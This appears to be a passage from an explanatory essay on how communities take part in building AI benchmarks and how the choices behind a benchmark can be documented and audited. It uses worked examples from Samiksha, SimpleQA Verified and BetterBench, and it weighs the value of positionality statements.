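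Táíwò would instead judge politics by what it achieves. He points to Flint, Michigan, where residents worked with scientists to prove that their tap water was unsafe. They needed clean water more than a respectful hearing. Like Alcoff, he cares about the effects of speaking as well as who speaks. By this measure, the elderly relatives in Samiksha's question about meals need safe advice more than a seat on a panel. But someone has to decide what counts as good advice for them, and the relatives may know things about their own meals that their family and the researchers don't.

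### Insiders who disagree

Handing the choices to communities doesn't remove disagreement. In the Pakistani workshop, two participants who both knew the country well disagreed about images of women in a bazaar. One thought the images should show traditional clothes, because that is what people would see there. The other replied that at least one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society".

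Discussion settled some factual matters. Participants learned that people in Skardu hold egg contests at Nauroz, a spring festival that one participant had never heard of in Lahore or Karachi. Discussion didn't settle what the images ought to show, and Qadri and colleagues don't claim that it always will. Samiksha's partners also disagreed. One wanted reassuring, even slightly optimistic answers, and another wanted complete answers with references.

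A community can also shut out its own minorities, as upper-caste villagers might shut Dalits out of a benchmark of local etiquette. Benchmark creators can partly address this by letting groups within a community write separate answers and publishing all of them. This preserves the disagreement, but a developer still has to choose which answer the model gives a particular user.

### The cost of taking part

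Giving communities more control takes more of their time. Samiksha's partner organisations were unpaid and could spare only a few one-hour sessions, which is largely why the researchers did the condensing. The team plans to pay the organisations in future and to let them review topics and scoring criteria. The data workers earned 10 rupees per question, or 8,100 rupees (less than $100) for all 810 questions.

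*The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), about a project that collected information on dishes from around the world, highlights less visible tasks, such as building accessible tools and earning people's trust. SEACrowd rewards contributors with authorship, which can help a young researcher's career but does little for a farmer. What contributors receive therefore affects who takes part. Paying everyone properly would help, but it would also make the project more dependent on its funders.

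### Comparing results without a common standard

If each community sets its own questions and standards, a score of 70% in one place doesn't mean the same as 70% in another. This makes it harder to tell which groups AI serves worst. It matters less for choosing between models, because each community can rank the same models by its own standard. In Samiksha, the human raters preferred Qwen3 in all three languages, and that result doesn't depend on Hindi and Malayalam speakers being equally strict.

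Evaluators from different communities can also share a task while setting their own expectations for the results. *Back to the Communities* (2025) sets out a procedure for judging AI images and had evaluators from eight countries use it. They all gave the models the same kind of prompt, such as one for "a person in" their own country. Before generating the images, each evaluator wrote down what a good one should and shouldn't include. Qadri and colleagues likewise want thick evaluations to complement simpler tests, since checking the shape of the Lotus Tower doesn't require a four-hour workshop.

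### Did taking part change anything?

A long list of contributors is weak evidence that participation changed a benchmark. *SEACrowd* (2024) thanks 23 people by name in its acknowledgements for submitting dataset records and writing code. This shows who did the work, but not whether any of them changed the plan.

A draft of the topics, questions and scoring rules, dated before the consultation, would be better evidence because readers could compare it with the final version. Pluralis comes close, because its team started with two categories of offence and had ten after reading annotators' explanations. A stronger test would have two teams write benchmarks on the same subject with the same budget, one with local people and one without. If the topics were much the same and the models ranked in the same order, participation would have made little difference to the content.

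An unchanged draft could also mean that the researchers had chosen well the first time, so the most informative cases are those in which participants and researchers wanted different things. The health organisations wanted Samiksha to let a chatbot answer a vague question by asking for more details, and to give it credit for doing so, but they could not insist and Samiksha did neither.

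## How can the selection process be audited?

The Samiksha team described the interviews as well as the final scoring criteria, so readers can tell that the team set aside the health organisations' request. Most benchmark papers describe only the final version. Half of the 30 popular papers that Kraft and colleagues read gave no criteria for recruiting annotators, so outsiders can't check whom the recruitment left out.

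A selection audit checks how designers chose the categories, items, contributors and reference answers, whereas an ordinary evaluation checks how models score. The audit needs a record of those decisions and tests of how much they mattered.

### A record of each decision

Suppose a team is building a benchmark of Indian festival food, with five annotators per group, and has to decide which groups get their own answers. Its record might look like this:

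| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options considered | One answer for India; one for each of five regions; separate answers for Hindus and Muslims in each region |
| Who proposed them | The lead researcher (the first two); an annotator from Lucknow (the third) |
| Who rejected the others | The lead researcher |
| Choice and reason | Five regions. Splitting them by religion would take 50 annotators, and the budget covers 30 |
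| Dissent | The annotator objected that Muslim dishes would lose every vote in the North |
| Date | Before recruitment began |

With this entry, a reader can distinguish a shortage of money, which a funder could fix, from a judgement that religion doesn't matter, which others could dispute. The entry also preserves the annotator's objection, which wouldn't appear in a list of majority answers. The record can identify people by role, since an annotator who depends on the project for income may not want her name beside a complaint.

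A sensible minimum would be one entry for each of the six decisions (unit, topics, items, reference answers, judge and combination). This format is a proposal, not established practice. Existing documentation tools cover parts of it, but the four most relevant have no separate place for rejected options or dissent.

### What existing tools ask for

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, just as every electronic component comes with one describing its properties and recommended uses. Their questions cover why the dataset was created, who created and funded it, whether it is a representative sample, and who collected the data and how much they were paid. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers, but a team could still answer every question honestly without mentioning any option it rejected.

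Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams were likely to avoid answering the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the stages of the work. Teams would probably also be more likely to answer a question about dissent if it appeared beside each decision rather than at the end of a form.

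In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) designed a similar document for language data. It includes the demographics of speakers and annotators, and a "curation rationale", which *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises as the decisions and assumptions behind the choice of sources. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) describe the current version, which has 17 elements, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. The guide recommends that teams draft the statement before they collect any data, because people forget their reasons. It also recommends that they have an outsider interview a project member, ask communities early which demographic categories are appropriate, and say openly what they don't know.

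According to the guide, teams should also publish the documentation in the dataset's own languages and in more widely used ones. This wouldn't necessarily help the resident of Sonsón, because SimpleQA's questions are in English, even those about Colombia.

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) graded 24 benchmarks in *BetterBench*, using 46 criteria drawn from published research and interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers and developers. Each benchmark received 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. Some criteria concern selection, such as whether domain experts took part and whether the designers stated their normative assumptions. But involving experts is only one of 14 equally weighted design criteria. A team that met the other 13 in full and consulted no experts would score 13 × 15 ÷ 14 = 13.9 out of 15 for design, well above the 10 that Reuel and colleagues consider reasonably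 good.

Zahra and colleagues offer six guiding questions:

- Who will use the AI system, and does the benchmark represent their knowledge traditions?
- Which languages do the prompts use, and how do these compare with the users' languages?
- What view of knowledge does "correct" imply?
- Who wrote the items, and what is their cultural, linguistic and disciplinary background?
- Which communities bear the cost if the benchmark gives a wrong picture of what AI can do for them?
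- Have members of those communities reviewed the evaluation before anyone relies on it to deploy a system?

These questions deal most directly with whose knowledge counts, but the answers to some of them are hard to check. A team that believes in its benchmark will say that it represents its users' knowledge traditions. The question about languages is much easier to check because the answer requires two sets of numbers.

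### Six tests

Documentation shows what the designers decided. To find out whether a decision mattered, an auditor has to calculate something.

| Test | What to calculate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | ½ × the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the items and its share of the target population | Zahra and colleagues published such gaps for languages; the single total is a proposal |
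| Concentration | 1 ÷ the sum of the contributors' squared shares | Standard in ecology and economics; a proposal for benchmarks |
| Removal | The score without one contributor's items − the full score | Published for clusters of similar questions; a proposal for contributors |
| Agreement | Agreement between annotators, separately for each category | Published practice |
| Other units and weights | The sum of each group's weight × its score, for several defensible groupings and weights | Published for subsets of questions; the tipping point below is a proposal |
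| Second panel | Topics that both panels chose ÷ all topics that either chose | A proposal |

An auditor can test coverage only if the designers have said whom the benchmark is for. Zahra and colleagues compared the languages of their 600 Chatbot Arena conversations with those of internet users. English's share of the conversations was 50.4 percentage points higher than its share of internet users, Chinese's was 17.6 points lower, and every other group had a smaller shortfall. Half the sum of these gaps, about 50%, is the proportion of conversations that would have to be in a different language for the shares to match. The result depends on the target population, and a company whose users are mostly in Britain could reasonably choose a different one.

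A small group of contributors can be skewed by chance. All eight Hindi and Tamil raters in Pluralis were Hindu, but about 80% of Indians are Hindu, so eight Indians picked at random would all be Hindu about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The raters' religion is therefore weak evidence that the recruiters favoured Hindus, though it does show that non-Hindu Indians had no say in those ratings.

The concentration test calculates the effective number of contributors, which is how many equal contributors would be as concentrated as the actual ones. If one person writes 60 of 100 questions and four others write ten each, the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5, although five people took part. The test requires a record of who wrote each question, which Haas and colleagues point out is missing from OpenAI's release of SimpleQA, but the formula also works for countries. Colombia accounts for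 128 of SimpleQA's 362 questions about the Global South, or 35%. That share alone contributes 0.125 to the sum of squares, so the effective number of countries must be below 8, however many countries the other questions cover.

A removal test shows whether one contributor can change a ranking. In this example, two models answer 100 questions, ten of them by the same person:

| | Right on the other 90 | Right on that person's 10 | Full score | Score without that person |
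|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 54 | 1 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Model B | 48 | 9 | 57.0% | 53.3% |

Model B wins only because of one person's questions. Removing items changes a model's score by the share of items removed, multiplied by the difference between its accuracy on the remaining items and its accuracy on the removed ones. The cluster of Colombian founding dates has little effect on scores because it makes up only 2.75% of SimpleQA, by Haas and colleagues' count. A model that got every question in the cluster wrong and 55% of the rest right would gain about 1.5 points (0.0275 × 55) if the cluster were removed.

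Overall agreement can hide a category on which annotators disagree. If they agree on 95% of 90 questions about food and 40% of ten questions about who may eat together, overall agreement is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%. The figures for each category also need a correction for chance. Zahra and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, apply their marking scheme to 52 questions. On evidentiary accessibility, their own program had given every question a 1, and the model agreed with it 98.1% of the time, so the model must have given a 1 to all but one question. Zahra and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that software can code the dimension reliably, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, is exactly 0 for such a result.

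For weights, the useful figure is the tipping point at which the ranking changes. Suppose Model A leads by 10 points in the larger of two groups and Model B leads by 20 points in the smaller one. Model A comes first overall only if the larger group's weight is above

20 ÷ (10 + 20) = 67%.

Population weights and equal weights therefore produce different winners only if the larger group makes up more than 67% of the population. With many models, Kendall's τ can summarise how much their ranking changes, as it did for Global MMLU.

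Changing the units takes more work because the auditor has to regroup the original answers, for example by region instead of country. The auditor can do this only if the designers kept the individual answers and released their code. Of the 24 benchmarks in *BetterBench*, 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, and four more had only a partial one.

### A second panel

The first five tests use categories that somebody has already chosen. To test the categories themselves, an auditor can give a second panel the same brief, such as "list the topics a model should know about to help people with everyday life here", without showing it the first panel's list. If the first panel chooses six topics and the second chooses eight, with four in common, the overlap is 4 ÷ (6 + 8 − 4) = 0.4.

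Existing lists suggest that the overlap could be low. Three of BLEND's six topics have no equivalent among Dev and colleagues' 13, so the overlap is at most 3 ÷ (6 + 13 − 3) = 0.19. This isn't a proper test, though, because the two teams had different briefs and some of their topics differ in breadth.

An overlap of 0.4 between two panels' topic lists means little without a comparison. Two panels of similar academics would also produce different lists, if only because people forget things, so the auditor should run at least two panels of each kind. If academics' lists overlap with those of other academics at 0.7 but with farmers' lists at 0.4, the choice of panel matters. If both figures are 0.4, the lists are noisy, and a longer list drawn from several panels would be safer. People from outside the panels should decide whether "festivals" and "rituals" count as the same topic, since that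 decision can change the result a lot.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many topics both panels missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation here gives 6 × 8 ÷ 4 = 12 topics in all. The two panels named ten between them, so they probably missed about two. This assumes that the panels' choices are independent. If they share blind spots, as two groups of graduates well might, the number missed is higher.

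### How Google researchers repaired SimpleQA

Haas and colleagues had no decision record when they cut SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to the 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified*. They also lacked contributors' names, so they looked for shared sources and similar questions.

| Rule | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Drop questions too similar in meaning or wording | 431 | 2,664 |
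| Drop questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their sites | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balance the types of answer, then the topics | 637 | 1,218 |
| Drop questions on which the sources conflict | 145 | 1,073 |
| Drop questions that three leading models all answer correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

The selection rules are clear enough for outsiders to dispute. At the second step, for example, the team kept the question about Tipacoque's founding and dropped those about Motavita and Turbo. When choosing among several questions for one place, the team preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. The errors of three American models thus helped determine which facts stayed in the benchmark.

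This preference may also have affected the scores. Of 13 models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did significantly worse on the new version, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. GPT-4o was one of the three filtering models, and the other two come from the same developer as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first on both versions, hardly changed. But the ranking changed little. Based on Haas and colleagues' figures, only two of the 78 pairs of models swapped places, even though more than three quarters of the questions had been removed.

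Haas and colleagues' repair dealt with repetition and wrong answers and made the mix of topics more even, but it didn't balance the questions by country, language or kind of knowledge. Each question still needs one short answer with a written source. Established encyclopedias remain the most common sources, which the team takes as a sign that the sources are "credible and varied", though this is good evidence only that they are credible.

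The rule about publishers removed 30% of the questions left at that stage. There is a good reason for the rule, unrelated to coverage, but it could easily have removed a larger share of questions for some countries than for others, since niche facts may appear on only a few websites. The paper includes no count by country. A team that only removes questions also can't add a subject that none of the original contributors thought of.

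*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of 2,104 factual questions chosen to reflect widespread interest among users, which gives users some influence over the topics. But each answer must appear in Wikipedia, and a topic that matters only to speakers of a small language is unlikely to attract widespread interest.

### Positionality statements

A positionality statement adds to a record of decisions by describing the people who made them and how their background and training may have shaped the work. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) recommends such statements and notes that they needn't reveal demographic or other sensitive details. Researchers can write about their discipline, experience and goals instead.

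The statement in *NLPositionality* is a good example because it shows readers which assumption to question. The researchers describe themselves as computer scientists who favour quantitative methods, and say they therefore assume a person's position can be characterised and fixed. They all live in the United States, and acknowledge that they know about the harms of biased datasets mostly from research, not from personal experience. Zahra and colleagues likewise write that their marking scheme reflects their commitments and that other schemes would produce different findings. They are honest about this but don't identify which findings would change, so an auditor would learn more from seeing the scores under a second scheme.

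Many statements are less informative. In *Disclosure without Engagement*, Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) analysed every positionality statement published from 2018 to 2024 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The number rose sharply in 2024, after the organisers recommended including one. They found some thoughtful statements, but also authors who listed parts of their identity without discussing how these affected the research, or who used identity to excuse what were really choices of method. Authors also failed to reflect on their ties to industry, which matter a great deal when companies build benchmarks for their own models. Listing an identity without discussing it may also lead readers to guess an author's views from stereotypes.

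Singh, Dechant and colleagues (2025) report similar findings about human-computer interaction research in *Exploring Positionality in HCI*. They reviewed 11 years of papers from CHI, the field's main conference, and surveyed 75 researchers. People often saw positionality statements as a box-ticking exercise, and authors seldom discussed how their position had influenced the research.

*Positionality and Its Problems*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, argues that researchers should abandon positionality statements, for three reasons. Authors can't credibly describe their own biases, because those biases shape the description. Science reduces bias through open competition between researchers rather than through their biographies. Personal disclosure also undermines the norms that keep research impartial.

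The first reason is weaker than it seems, because an incomplete statement can still tell readers something useful, such as that nobody on the team speaks Hausa. The second is stronger, and a published dataset with clear methods helps an auditor more than a paragraph about the authors' backgrounds. But competition can't correct a benchmark's faults if the people who would notice them, like the resident of Sonsón, are unable to compete. The third is partly a practical matter, which the ACM FAccT (2026) guide for authors addresses by making the statements optional and keeping them out of anonymous submissions if they might identify the authors.

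Anonymous review doesn't protect authors who reveal personal details in a positionality statement once the paper is published. *'Ugh, it's a difficult topic'*, an article about these statements in library science, cites a piece by Oswald, who argues in its title that they shouldn't force researchers to "out" themselves. Reuel and colleagues left positionality statements out of their scoring to avoid pressing benchmark developers to reveal sensitive information. The danger is greater for annotators. XL-SafetyBench had two native speakers per country, and a colleague could easily identify one of them from a list of religion, age and profession.

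It may be better to put this information in the decision record, next to the choice it affected. A note such as "Nobody on the team keeps Ramadan, so two people who do checked the questions about fasting" is more useful than a list of the authors' religions, and it exposes nobody.

### Who audits, and at what cost

A company that pays for an audit of its own benchmark can choose a sympathetic auditor, and a community organisation may choose one who shares its leaders' views. A sensible minimum is to publish who appointed and paid the auditor, and to let others repeat the tests. Reuel and colleagues checked their own assessment against their own criteria and reported that it met all the applicable ones. This is better than no check, but the channel on their website for disputing scores is a stronger safeguard.

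Records also depend on people being willing to write things down. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and agreed with its maker, Epoch AI, to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. A datasheet includes a question about who paid for a dataset, but that doesn't help if the parties have agreed not to answer. Even people who keep honest records will leave out options that nobody thought of and objections that annotators kept to themselves because they needed the work. Designers can also revise their stated reasons afterwards, so the entries need dates. Gebru and colleagues add that documentation can expose an organisation to legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

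Filling in the six entries of a decision record might take an afternoon, but running panels in several countries could cost more than a small benchmark. Reuel and colleagues warn that strict requirements, such as involving domain experts, may hold back researchers with less money and fewer connections, and so reduce the diversity of the people who create benchmarks. An audit rule meant to widen participation could have the same effect. It would be fairer to set stricter requirements for widely used benchmarks and large companies, and to ask volunteer projects for little beyond the decision record.

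No audit can certify that a benchmark is neutral, because the auditor has to choose a target to measure it against. Suppose 95% of a country's people speak one language and 5% speak another, and a benchmark has 1,000 questions. If 950 questions are in the first language and 50 in the second, the coverage gap is zero when the target is each language's share of the population, but 45 percentage points when the target is equal coverage of both languages. With 500 questions in each language, the two figures swap. An auditor can report both gaps without treating either target as the neutral one.
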